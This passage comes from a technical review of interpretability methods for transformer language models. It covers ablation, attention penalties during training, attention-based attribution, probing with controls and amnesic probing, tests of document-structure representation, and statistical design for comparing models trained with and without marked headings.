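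An intervention can also overstate a head's importance. If some entry in a head's output is normally between 4 and 6, later layers have learned to work with values in that range. Setting the entry to zero gives those layers an input unlike any they received in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Kadem and Zheng describe mean ablation as a partial remedy. It replaces the output with its average over many texts, about 5 in this example, which removes the variation between texts but keeps the constant part. Patching uses vectors from real texts, but it can still combine them in ways that no single text would produce.

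Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that a pattern might form early in training and later lose its purpose, while the rest of the network remains so entangled with it that removing it causes damage. They compare such a pattern to the human tailbone. Better replacement values would not rule out this possibility. Chen and colleagues changed the training itself to test whether a model needs a pattern in order to learn.

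### A penalty on syntactic attention

Chen and colleagues studied heads that link grammatically related words, the kind Clark and colleagues had found in BERT. They trained new BERT models and scored them with a similar test, using the best head for each grammatical relation.

In ordinary training, the pattern appeared suddenly. The score for finding parents rose sharply at about the same point in every run, as the model's prediction error began to fall steeply. Soon afterwards, the model improved on BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Only one sentence in each pair is grammatical, as with "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is correct if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

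This order of events suggests that the attention pattern helps the model learn grammar, but both could also result from something else. The researchers therefore added a term to the training loss:

L(x) = L_MLM(x) + λ Σᵢ Σ_{j ∈ D(i)} γ(i, j)

L_MLM is BERT's usual error in predicting hidden words, and D(i) is the set of words whose grammatical parent is word i. The strength of each link is

γ(i, j) = max α(i→j) + max α(j→i)

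where α is an attention weight and each maximum is taken over all heads and layers. A positive λ penalises attention between linked words and a negative λ rewards it. If a text has 400 links with a γ of 1 each, setting λ to 0.001 adds 0.4 to the loss. An automatic parser supplied the links, so some were probably wrong.

The penalty depends only on the strongest attention weight in each direction, so a model could reduce the penalty by spreading a connection thinly over many heads. The experiment therefore mainly targets specialised heads and may leave other grammatical information in place.

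### Results of suppression and promotion

The table shows averages and standard errors over three random seeds after 100,000 training steps. GLUE is the collection of general language tests that Ponkshe and colleagues also used.

| Training | Prediction error | GLUE | Grammar (BLiMP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 |
| Syntactic attention promoted | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 0.59 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
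| Syntactic attention suppressed | 2.02 ± 0.01 | 0.69 ± 0.02 | 0.67 ± 0.03 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.00 | 0.75 ± 0.01 |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training lowered grammar accuracy from 0.74 to 0.67, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the pattern is necessary for handling complex grammar. The difference was statistically significant but only about twice its standard error, so its size is uncertain. Because guessing would score 0.5, the suppressed models kept roughly 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over chance. The suppressed models had evidently learned much of the grammar in some other way, and the researchers acknowledge that a model eventually finds alternatives for some of these abilities.

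Promoting the pattern did not improve the model's grammar. It lowered GLUE scores from 0.74 to 0.59 and raised prediction error more than suppressing the pattern did. One likely reason is that heads forced to attend strongly to grammatically related words have less attention left for other useful words.

Brief suppression at the start of training slightly reduced the prediction error. The researchers chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest error of the durations they tried, which probably exaggerates the benefit, and the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. With suppression, the models began to improve earlier, at around 6,000 steps, apparently by using more distant words as context. How long suppression lasted mattered a good deal. Models released from suppression during this improvement did worst, and those released well after it never showed the usual sudden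 rise in syntactic attention.

Chen and colleagues also examined the 25 BERT models that Sellam and colleagues trained with different seeds. The models that scored higher on syntactic attention were not better at grammar or at predicting hidden words. A researcher who had only these ordinary models might have concluded that syntactic attention was irrelevant.

The results are consistent with each other if a model needs a certain amount of syntactic attention and gains nothing from more. All 25 ordinary models may have had enough, in which case the differences between them would not matter. If attention to headings works the same way, a 20% increase might make no difference to a model that already had enough, as the plain Longformer may have.

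Chen and colleagues recognise that the penalty may have affected more than syntactic attention. None of the four kinds of model in the table had a penalty on attention to unrelated words at similar distances, so there is no comparison to show how much harm comes from constraining attention at all. The grammar score consistently rose after the attention pattern appeared, even when the researchers shifted the pattern's timing. This strengthens the case for a connection, although a closely related change inside the model could also explain it.

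These results concern syntax, not document structure. Grammatically related words are usually a few words apart in the same sentence, while a heading may be hundreds of words from the text in its section. A similar experiment on headings would penalise attention between each paragraph and its heading, then test whether the model could still match each paragraph to its section.

### The same penalty in next-word models

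Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, reused this penalty to study how well a language model's predictions fit human reading times. These predictions can help estimate how long people spend reading each word, because people tend to linger on unexpected words. As training continues, the fit improves up to a point and then often declines, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text. The fit tends to peak at about the time specialised attention heads appear.

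They trained small two-layer GPT-2 models and applied the penalty at two strengths. As in BERT, the penalty reduced syntactic attention and lowered grammar scores. But by the end of training, the penalized models tended to fit reading times better than the ordinary model did, on four collections of reading data. The same attention pattern can therefore improve one outcome while worsening another, so a claim that a model benefits from attention to headings has to specify the task.

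Aoyama and Wilcox also removed single heads from trained models. They calculated 200 correlations between how specialised a head was and how much its removal changed the fit to reading times. Some were strong, including one of 0.7 in a 70-million-parameter model. But the direction varied between model families, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. They concluded that particular heads could not explain the decline. Their training experiment showed an effect that did not appear reliably when they removed heads one at a time, although the penalty reduced the decline without always preventing it.

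### Predicting the effect of removal from attention

Training experiments take a lot of compute, and even simple ablations require running the model again for each part removed. Attention weights are available from a single run, so they would be useful if they predicted the effects of ablations. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) found that attention weights can predict these effects if researchers first calibrate them against real ablations.

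Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient. The predicted importance of a passage s is

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ aₕ(s)

where aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to the passage while the model writes its answer, and θₕ is the head's coefficient. To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples and hid random parts of each one 32 times, with every part having an even chance of being hidden. They then chose the coefficients that best predicted how the probability of the model's answer changed. Hiding about half of the parts at once also helps with redundancy. If two passages contain the same fact, both will be missing in about a quarter of the trials.

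A simple example with two heads shows why the coefficients matter.

| Part of the text | Attention from head A | Attention from head B | Average | Score if θ is 0 for A and 10 for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| First sentence | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.6 |

The heading receives twice as much attention as the first sentence on average, but the model is predicted to depend three times as much on the first sentence. Head A could, for instance, be one that mostly attends to attention sinks.

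Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries, answers to questions and the reasoning that some models write before answering. They checked whether removing the five highest-scoring parts lowered the probability of the answer, and whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 did better than averaged attention and gradients, and about as well as a method that needs many ablations for every new text. Averaged attention did particularly badly for Phi-3.5-Mini. When this model was asked about the shortest field goal in a report of an American football match, one head attended to the three relevant distances, but the average over all heads gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary word.

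The coefficients also worked well on tasks other than those used to learn them, which suggests that how a model uses its heads is fairly stable across tasks. But they are specific to one model, so a paired comparison would require calibrating each model separately.

AT2 learns from ablations and is evaluated on them, so its success shows that attention can predict the effect of hiding text. Any problems with hiding text as a measure of what a model uses therefore apply to AT2 as well. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that read images, using one attention feature per head (1,152 in its example).

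In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network to predict from BERT's last-layer attention which words people would mark as important. On a collection of ungrammatical sentences, it reached an F1 score of 0.468, compared with 0.356 for the best of 13 other methods. These scores measure how well the predictions match human judgement (plausibility), not whether BERT relied on those words (faithfulness).

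### Attention in models of single cells

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports a less favourable result for attention in biology. It studies Geneformer, a transformer trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells, with genes in place of words. Researchers have used Geneformer's attention weights to infer which genes regulate which others, much as others have used attention to infer document structure. Kendiukhov tested these inferences against laboratory experiments that reduced the activity of one gene at a time and recorded which other genes changed in activity.

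Attention weights in early layers matched known interactions between proteins, and those in late layers matched known regulatory links. To test whether the weights could also predict which genes changed in the experiments, Kendiukhov used AUROC, the probability that a gene that changed scores higher than one that did not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Information used to predict which genes change | AUROC |
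|---|---|
| Attention between the two genes | 0.704 |
| Correlation between their activity | 0.703 |
| How much the second gene's activity varies | 0.881 |
| Three simple measures of the second gene | 0.895 |

Adding attention to the three simple measures changed the result by −0.0004 in a dataset of almost 560,000 gene pairs. Attention alone had looked informative because it partly reflected these simple properties, which do not measure the relation between two genes. In a second type of cell, attention scored higher than correlation (0.747 versus 0.658) but again added almost nothing to the simple measures. Attention to headings could likewise predict some outcome only because headings are short, appear early or contain rare words.

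Kendiukhov also removed the heads that best matched known regulation, with the following effect on the AUROC of the attention weights.

| Heads removed, out of 324 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| 20 that best match known regulation | 0.703 |
| 50 that best match known regulation | 0.701 |
| 20 chosen at random | 0.697 |

Only the random removal had a significant effect, and Kendiukhov concluded that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. The experiment's design may explain this result. The baseline of 0.704 is the figure for attention in layer 13, and if the scores after removal also come from that layer, removing heads from later layers could not affect them. Removing every head in layer 14 did leave the score exactly unchanged. The heads that match regulation tend to be in late layers, whereas most randomly chosen heads would be in earlier ones that feed into layer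 13. The regulatory heads also had 23 times as much effect on the model's final output as random heads did.

The finding that attention adds nothing to the simple measures does not depend on these removals and is much firmer. It does not contradict Cohen-Wang and colleagues, because they predicted changes in the output of the model whose attention they measured, while Kendiukhov predicted changes in living cells. Geneformer may not have learned enough about regulation for any reading of its attention to predict those changes. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) notes that models of this kind do not consistently beat simpler methods at predicting such experiments. Kendiukhov also had no positive control, which would have shown whether the tests could detect known regulatory effects.

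## Probes and task performance as separate evidence of learned structure

Attention weights show where a token takes information from, but not what its vector contains afterwards. A probe reads the vectors directly, so it could detect a heading's content in the vectors of the text below it, even if later layers give the heading almost no attention. Behavioural tests, such as asking a model to restore shuffled text, need no access to the model's internals.

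### Seven probes for document structure

To build a probe, researchers save the vectors a trained model produces for documents whose structure they know. They then train a classifier to predict a structural label from each vector and test it on other documents.

Buchmann and colleagues built seven probes from 2,499 papers on F1000Research, an open publishing platform. They tested two models for long documents, LED (a version of Longformer that also generates text) and LongT5. They represented each element (a title, heading or paragraph) by the vectors of its first and last tokens, and used a linear classifier to make predictions from those vectors. For questions about two elements, they joined the vectors of both end to end.

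Each model had two controls. In one, the model received each element without the rest of the paper. In the other, random weights replaced all the model's weights except those in the embedding layer. The table gives LED's accuracy in per cent, with the share of the most common label in the test set for comparison.

| What the probe predicts | Most common label | LED | LED without context | Random weights |
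|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section, subsection or paragraph | 40.0 | 94.0 | 92.8 | 88.2 |
| First, middle or last among siblings | 33.3 | 86.1 | 65.5 | 56.4 |
| Whether two elements share a parent | 50.0 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 58.4 |
| Whether one element is the other's parent | 50.0 | 85.7 | 84.8 | 82.9 |
| Whether one element is above the other in the hierarchy | 50.0 | 89.5 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| Depth in the hierarchy | 39.0 | 84.1 | 82.4 | 73.8 |
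| Number of links between two elements | 20.0 | 41.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 |

The highest score, 94.0% for the type of element, is weak evidence of learned structure. The model with random weights reaches 88.2%, which gives it about nine tenths of LED's lead over always guessing the most common label. It kept its trained word and position embeddings, and Buchmann and colleagues point out that a word such as "Introduction" or the length of an element can reveal its type.

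Position among siblings is much better evidence of learned structure. Telling whether an element comes first or last requires comparing it with its neighbours, and accuracy falls by more than 20 points without context. LongT5 follows the same pattern, with accuracy of 92.0% in context, 61.1% without it and 58.0% with random weights.

Both models beat both controls on all seven probes, and Buchmann and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to represent document structure during pretraining. That conclusion is sound for position, but LED beat random weights by only 2.8 points on the parent probe, which comes closest to testing whether a model knows what text belongs under which heading.

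### Pairs that a linear probe cannot compare

Buchmann and colleagues found it surprising that the probes did so much worse on shared parents than on parenthood, since anyone who knows the parents of two elements also knows whether they are siblings. They suggested that the information about the two parents is hard to combine. Part of the difficulty is in the probe. A linear classifier on two joined vectors adds a score for one element to a score for the other:

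s(a, b) = f(a) + g(b)

Take two headings, H₁ and H₂, with one paragraph each, p₁ and p₂. Whatever the model has learned,

s(H₁, p₁) + s(H₂, p₂) = s(H₁, p₂) + s(H₂, p₁)

The correct pairs are on the left and the wrong ones on the right. To classify all four correctly, the probe would have to score both correct pairs above its threshold and both wrong pairs below it, which would make the left side larger than the right. It can therefore classify at most three of the four correctly, even if every vector records exactly which section its element belongs to. The same argument applies to siblings.

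The 85.7% for parenthood is therefore probably largely due to easier pairs, such as those where the supposed parent is a paragraph. A bilinear probe, which multiplies the entries of one vector by those of the other, could match a paragraph to its own heading.

### Adding structure to the input

Buchmann and colleagues next supplied the missing structure by marking each element's type or depth with special tokens, embeddings or both. A baseline put the same separator token before every element to mark only the boundaries. They pretrained each version for a further 15,000 steps with its own kind of signal.

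Marking depth raised the depth probe's accuracy to almost 100%, as expected, because the input now contained the answer. The probe for position among siblings is more informative. LED scored 87.1% on it with separators and 96.3% when both tokens and embeddings marked depth. Accuracy on parenthood rose only from 86.3% to 88.7%.

They also tested the models on two collections of questions. QASPER contains questions about papers on language processing, and Evidence Inference asks whether a treatment in a clinical trial had a significant effect. In both, a model must answer the question and select the supporting paragraphs. The table gives F1 scores averaged over three seeds. The last column shows the best of eight versions with types or depths.

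| Model and task | No added structure | Separators | Best with type or depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LED, QASPER answers | 36.80 | 37.35 | 39.08 |
| LED, QASPER evidence | 42.05 | 42.54 | 44.64 |
| LED, Evidence Inference answers | 74.30 | 75.17 | 76.49 |
| LED, Evidence Inference evidence | 61.55 | 66.81 | 67.07 |
| LongT5, QASPER answers | 45.89 | 45.54 | 46.76 |
| LongT5, QASPER evidence | 52.09 | 54.12 | 56.14 |
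| LongT5, Evidence Inference answers | 81.54 | 81.08 | 81.42 |
| LongT5, Evidence Inference evidence | 70.39 | 75.92 | 77.23 |

When LED selected evidence from clinical trials, separators alone accounted for 5.26 of the 5.52 points gained. Only two of the eight versions that included element types or depths did better than separators alone. Without the separator baseline, nearly the whole gain would have looked like a benefit of knowing which elements are headings and how they nest.

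The way the models select evidence may explain this result. The classifier reads the vector of each paragraph's first token. Separators make this a dedicated token that can collect information about the paragraph, instead of the paragraph's first word. The other scores fit this explanation. Embeddings add no token, and LED with embeddings alone scored 60.67 and 61.05, slightly below the version with no added structure. Every version with any kind of added token scored at least 64.19.

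The QASPER results give more support to types and depths. Separators accounted for only 0.49 of LED's 2.59-point gain in evidence selection and about half of LongT5's gain. These figures are still biased somewhat in favour of structure, because the last column reports the best of eight test scores. To save computation, Buchmann and colleagues also pretrained only one model per version and varied the seed only in the final training on each task, so the averages over three seeds do not reflect chance differences in pretraining.

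### Correlations between probes and tasks

If better internal information about structure improves performance, versions of a model with higher probe scores should also do better on the tasks. This was often true for LED. Its QASPER evidence scores correlated at 0.62 with scores on the probe for position among siblings and at 0.61 with scores on the probe for elements higher in the hierarchy. LongT5's evidence scores had correlations of 0.61 and 0.65 with scores on the parent probe.

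In contrast, the correlations for LongT5's answers were mostly negative. All seven were negative on Evidence Inference, ranging from −0.06 to −0.25, and six of seven were negative on QASPER, where the lowest was −0.31. None of the negative values was statistically significant. Buchmann and colleagues noted that the model's text-generating part produces these answers, and suggested that this part needs added structure less.

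The researchers took the significant positive correlations as a sign that better representation of structure leads to better performance. However, adding a token to every paragraph could raise both scores without one increase causing the other. They also acknowledged that each pair of scores comes from two models, one pretrained on the probing papers and the other on the task documents.

The statistical significance of the correlations is doubtful too. Each correlation apparently uses 30 task scores, three for each of ten versions, but only ten different probe scores. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation has to exceed 0.36 with 30 independent pairs and 0.63 with ten. However, averaging the three runs for each version before calculating the correlations would probably raise them somewhat.

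### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving every word a random label. If "prices" receives label 17, it keeps that label in every sentence. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

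They tested probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, on ELMo, an earlier recurrent language model.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network can memorise almost any labels, so its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also rank two layers differently from accuracy. ELMo's first layer scored 97.2 and its second 96.6, but the second had the higher selectivity, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may just make it easier to identify the word. Two separately trained models could differ in the same way, so if StructFormer had a higher probe score than the plain Longformer, their selectivity would need to be compared too.

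*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the method's control task as unlike natural language because it gives "love" only one label, though the word can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where one kind of probe had the lowest selectivity, but another test in the same paper pointed the opposite way. It questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels.

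A better control for document structure would target position, because titles come first and reference lists last. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such controls for probes of a model's written reasoning. One gives all vectors from the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn from position alone. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the paper's main analysis did better than the shuffled-label control. A researcher could likewise shuffle depth labels among elements at the same place in different papers.

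### Recent probes of position and hierarchy

Position is a problem for one of the most relevant recent studies. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) trained small models with the same data and setup but different ways of encoding position. They used linear probes to predict a token's position in the text, its segment's number and its position within that segment. Segments ended at a line break, full stop or similar mark, so most were probably sentences. The table gives the share of variation the probe explained (R²) in each model's best layer.

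| Position encoding | Position in text | Segment number | Place within segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Relative | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Rotary (a relative method common in current models) | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

Lequeu and colleagues concluded that models with only relative encodings do not reliably encode document structure. But segment numbers rise steadily through a text, so a vector that records a token's position also gives a good estimate of its segment, even if it contains no information about boundaries. The first two columns are nearly identical, which suggests that both probes mostly measured position. Place within a segment is harder to guess from position, and all the models encoded it fairly well. LongT5 uses relative positions, yet scored 92.0% on position among siblings.

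The study's finding about layers is firmer. In the model with absolute positions, R² for the segment number fell from 0.79 in the second-to-last layer to 0.23 in the last. A separate training experiment linked a similar drop to predicting hidden words from the whole vector. Probing only the last layer could therefore miss structure in earlier layers.

*H-Probes* (2026) found depth much easier to recover than relations in large language models. On questions about abstract trees, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.911 for depth and 0.371 for the distance between two points. LED had a similar gap between depth and the number of links, but neither result shows that a model can match text to headings. For rhetorical structure, *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (2025) found that model size alone did not improve performance.

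A comparison of paired models can also use probes instead of attention scores. Fan and colleagues probed models trained with and without metadata, giving each model empty markers in place of the metadata. The models trained with quality or subject labels encoded a document's topic better than the standard model, and more detailed labels helped slightly more. The probes were small neural networks, which can memorise, and they tested for topic rather than structure. The same design would suit StructFormer if headings were left unmarked during the test.

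### Amnesic probing

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting the information and measuring the damage. They trained a linear probe for a property, then removed from every vector the direction the probe relied on. If w is that direction, with length 1, the new vector is

h′ = h − (h · w)w

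Removing the component of h = (3, 4) along w = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). They trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the process until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

The table shows results for BERT's last layer, where BERT originally predicted about 94% of words correctly. Accuracy was this high because the words were visible in the input.

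| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% that guessing would give, but removing the boundary information did not hurt task performance. Across the six properties they studied, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal. The random control matters most for grammatical relations, because removing them severely hurt performance but deleted so many directions that removing random ones did nearly as much damage.

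The result for phrases also depends on the test. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random removal did. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last. The method removes only information that a linear probe can find.

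A test for headings would delete the information that distinguishes heading tokens from paragraph tokens in several layers, then measure how well the model predicts the text below the heading. If this worsened StructFormer's predictions more than the plain model's, and deleting random information affected both equally, that would be good evidence that StructFormer relies more on the distinction.

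### Outlines and shuffled text

*HiBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested large language models on research papers by asking them to extract outlines, deal with sections in the wrong order and answer questions. The average score was 23.8%. Marking the structure with XML-style tags instead of giving plain text improved results by only 1.1%.

A model that understands structure may still score low. Llama 3.1 scored 43.7% with 70 billion parameters and 16.5% with 405 billion, which suggests that something other than understanding, perhaps the required answer format, affected the results. The models are also old, and their training text may have contained little explicit structure. Freeburg notes that the developers of Llama 3 removed Markdown symbols from web pages, and that C4, a widely used web collection, kept only lines ending in punctuation such as a full stop, which removes most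 headings.

*BeDiscovER* (2025) reports a test in which a language model had to put shuffled sentences back in order. When there were more than 17 sentences, the model never restored the whole order and placed only about 15% of them correctly, compared with roughly 30% to 40% for models trained for this task. Sentence order depends more on a text's argument than on its sections, so this is mainly a test of rhetorical structure.

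Supplying structure can help a model answer questions, as *LongDocBench* (2026) found with tables of contents for long documents. Formatting alone helps less reliably. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) presented identical facts as Markdown, plain text, prose and tables. Plain text was best or tied for best in four of five cases where the format made a difference. In one of these cases, three quarters of the model's wrong answers with Markdown were refusals, so the format partly affected whether the model answered at all.

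### False headings

A heading adds words to a text whether or not it is the right heading. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) separated the effect of the added words from the effect of the right heading. They used a search system that turns passages into vectors and finds those closest to a question. A language model first wrote new outlines for 200 Wikipedia articles and 1,585 QASPER papers, which it received without their headings. The researchers then prefixed each passage with either its own title and headings or a set of the same depth from another document.

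Correct headings scored 0.010 higher than false ones on Wikipedia and 0.016 higher on QASPER, on a 0-to-1 scale that is higher when relevant passages are ranked nearer the top. False headings did no better than no headings, and sometimes did worse. The effects were small but statistically significant. Cutting the text at section boundaries instead of at fixed lengths helped two to four times as much as adding headings, so boundaries were again more useful than labels.

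The outlines are evidence that a language model can infer sections from the text alone. On QASPER, searches worked as well with the outlines as with the papers' own headings, though on Wikipedia the original headings worked slightly better.

The false headings came from other documents, so they usually had the wrong topic as well as the wrong place in the hierarchy. The search system may have benefited only from relevant words in the correct headings. Swapping headings between sections of the same paper would keep the general topic and test more strictly whether a model connects a heading with its own section.

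## Controls for a comparison between two trained models

Kuehlkamp and colleagues also tested false headings, so they could separate the effect of the right heading from the effect of extra words. An attention comparison needs the same kind of conditions. To find out whether a model trained with marked headings attends to them because they are headings, an experimenter repeating the StructFormer study would first need to decide which models to train and how many times, since no later analysis can make up for a missing group of models. Decisions about how to read the attention weights come afterwards and require far fewer resources.

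### Models trained with random headings

StructFormer's global tokens gave it extra routes for passing information across the document, a trained set of global matrices, and highly visible tokens that could have become attention sinks. Any of these could change its attention without teaching it anything about headings. The experimenter can control for these effects by training a third model with the same number of global tokens, chosen at random. If this model's attention to real headings rises as much as StructFormer's, the rise did not depend on marking headings as global.

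Headings are phrases, so the random tokens should be grouped into phrases too. For a paper with 14 headings of seven tokens each, the experimenter can draw 14 runs of seven consecutive tokens from the ordinary text, one from each section. Drawing new runs each time the model receives the paper keeps the model from learning which phrases are marked.

The closest precedent is an image study, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. They compared the highlights for a network trained on correct labels with those for a network trained on shuffled labels. The second network got more than 95% of its training images right, which it could do only by memorising their labels. One method, Guided Backpropagation, still highlighted most of a handwritten digit for the network trained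 on shuffled labels, although that network had learned nothing general about which shape goes with which label. A sensible-looking map of this kind therefore cannot explain what a network has learned about digits.

Unlike a network trained on shuffled labels, a random-heading model still learns to fill in hidden words from normal text, so it can learn a good deal about headings from their wording and position. The comparison therefore tests what the marking added, not whether the model has learned anything about headings.

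In one of the three text collections, Xiang's random paragraph labels reduced attention across boundaries about as much as the true labels did, so this kind of control can account for nearly all of an effect.

If the budget allows a fourth group, its global tokens could be the opening words of ordinary paragraphs. Buchmann and colleagues found that plain separators produced much of the benefit of marking structure, so a model trained with marked headings might have learned only where blocks of text begin. If so, marking paragraph openings should have a similar effect.

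### Repeated training runs

Careful measurement can establish that one model attends more to headings than another. But the claim that marking headings makes models attend to them is about a training method, and each training run provides only one observation of a method's effect.

Sellam and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in gender bias. They built systems on their 25 BERT models to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and scored each system's bias as the correlation between its gender preferences for 60 occupations and the actual share of women and men in those jobs. Accuracy was 62.6%, plus or minus 1.2 points, but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Training each model further on text with swapped pronouns lowered the average bias score from 0.423 to 0.261, and the scores then ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. A researcher comparing only one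 model of each kind could have picked an original model at 0.1 and a further-trained one at 0.4, and concluded that the extra training increases bias. Attention to headings could vary as widely between models that predict text equally well.

Measuring more pairs of headings and keywords does not solve this problem. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs, τ the standard deviation between pairs within a run, r the number of runs per group and n the number of pairs measured in each run. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

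√(2(σ²/r + τ²/(rn)))

Suppose σ is 8% of the average attention weight, τ is 100% of it, and the experimenter measures 10,000 pairs. With one run per group, the standard error is 11.4%. Measuring a million pairs reduces it only to 11.3%, while training four models per group and keeping 10,000 pairs reduces it to 5.7%. An analysis that treats the pairs as the only source of variation would give a standard error of 1.4%. A difference of 20% would then appear to be 14 standard errors, but the correct figure with one run per group is less than two.

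A permutation test treats each training run as one observation. If marking headings has no effect, every way of assigning the labels "marked" and "plain" to the runs was equally likely. With six runs, there are 20 ways to label three "marked" and three "plain". Even if every marked model gives headings more weight than every plain model, swapping the two labels gives an equally extreme difference in the opposite direction, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per group, there are 70 ways to assign the labels, and the smallest p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

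| Runs per group | Ways to divide the runs | Smallest p-value, separate runs | Smallest p-value, paired runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 0.031 |

The last column applies when each marked model has a plain partner that started from the same weights, as in the further training on swapped pronouns. Pairing removes the variation that partners share, so it can reveal smaller effects. But the permutation test can then only swap labels within each pair, which gives 2ʳ arrangements for r pairs, so it needs at least six pairs to reach a p-value below 0.05. A paired t-test can reach smaller p-values with fewer runs if the differences are roughly normally distributed, but three or four pairs are too few to check this.

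The choice of test documents is a second source of random variation. Sellam and colleagues also compared further training on text with swapped pronouns with training from scratch on such text, and found that bias was 0.064 lower with training from scratch. To estimate the uncertainty, they repeatedly resampled, with replacement, the 25 runs of each kind and the 60 occupations. The p-value was 0.132 when they resampled both, 0.005 when they resampled only the runs, and 0.053 when they resampled only the occupations. A heading study would resample runs and whole papers, because passages from one paper share an author and a style. The mathematical justification for resampling assumes many runs, so the permutation test is safer with three or four.

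Ponkshe and colleagues appear to have started both models from the published Longformer. If so, repeating the training would vary the order of the papers and which words are hidden, but not the starting weights. Even ten repetitions would support a claim only about further training of that Longformer.

### Reading each model with the mask on and off

After training both models, the experimenter can run each one twice on the same test passages, once with the heading tokens set as global and once with no global tokens. This needs no further training because, according to Hugging Face's documentation, users supply the global mask when they run a model. The table shows what each combination of model and mask measures.

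| Global tokens in training | Test without global tokens | Test with headings global |
|---|---|---|
| None | The baseline | The mask's effect on a model that never trained with it |
| Headings | The lasting effect of training with marked headings | That effect and the mask's together |
| Random phrases | The lasting effect of training with any global tokens | Whether practice with other global tokens carries over to headings |

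The column without global tokens gives the fairest comparison, at least for attention from keywords to headings, because every model in that column computes this attention with matrices trained for that purpose.

The plain model with the mask on is the hardest case to interpret. Switching the mask on uses its global matrices for the first time, and these are still copies of the ordinary matrices as they were before training. They directly determine what headings attend to. From the second layer onwards, they also affect the attention that headings receive, because each heading's vector has already passed through them. A low figure could therefore result from the untrained global matrices, even if the model had learned to attend to headings. The experimenter can copy the trained ordinary matrices into the global ones before the test and report the results with and without this step.

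Switching the mask off could also make predictions much worse for a model that always trained with global tokens, as removing a familiar start marker did in Barbero and colleagues' experiment. The experimenter should therefore record prediction error in every cell of the table. If StructFormer's error jumps without global tokens, its attention weights in that condition come from a malfunctioning model. Leaving out the global tokens for a random half of the training documents would make both conditions familiar, but the resulting model would no longer exactly replicate StructFormer.

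### Comparing headings with similar text

A model trained with marked headings may attend more to headings because it attends more to all short phrases, all rare words or everything near the start of a passage. To rule out these explanations, the experimenter can pair each heading with a non-heading phrase that has the same number of tokens, words of similar frequency and the same distance from the keyword.

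Matching only the number of tokens is not enough. As a baseline, Basu and Chakraborty used random sets of words that had the right size, but not necessarily similar positions or frequencies. Where the gradient did worse than these sets, it tended to give its highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence. Position and frequency can therefore strongly influence a measure of importance, and headings are unusual in both.

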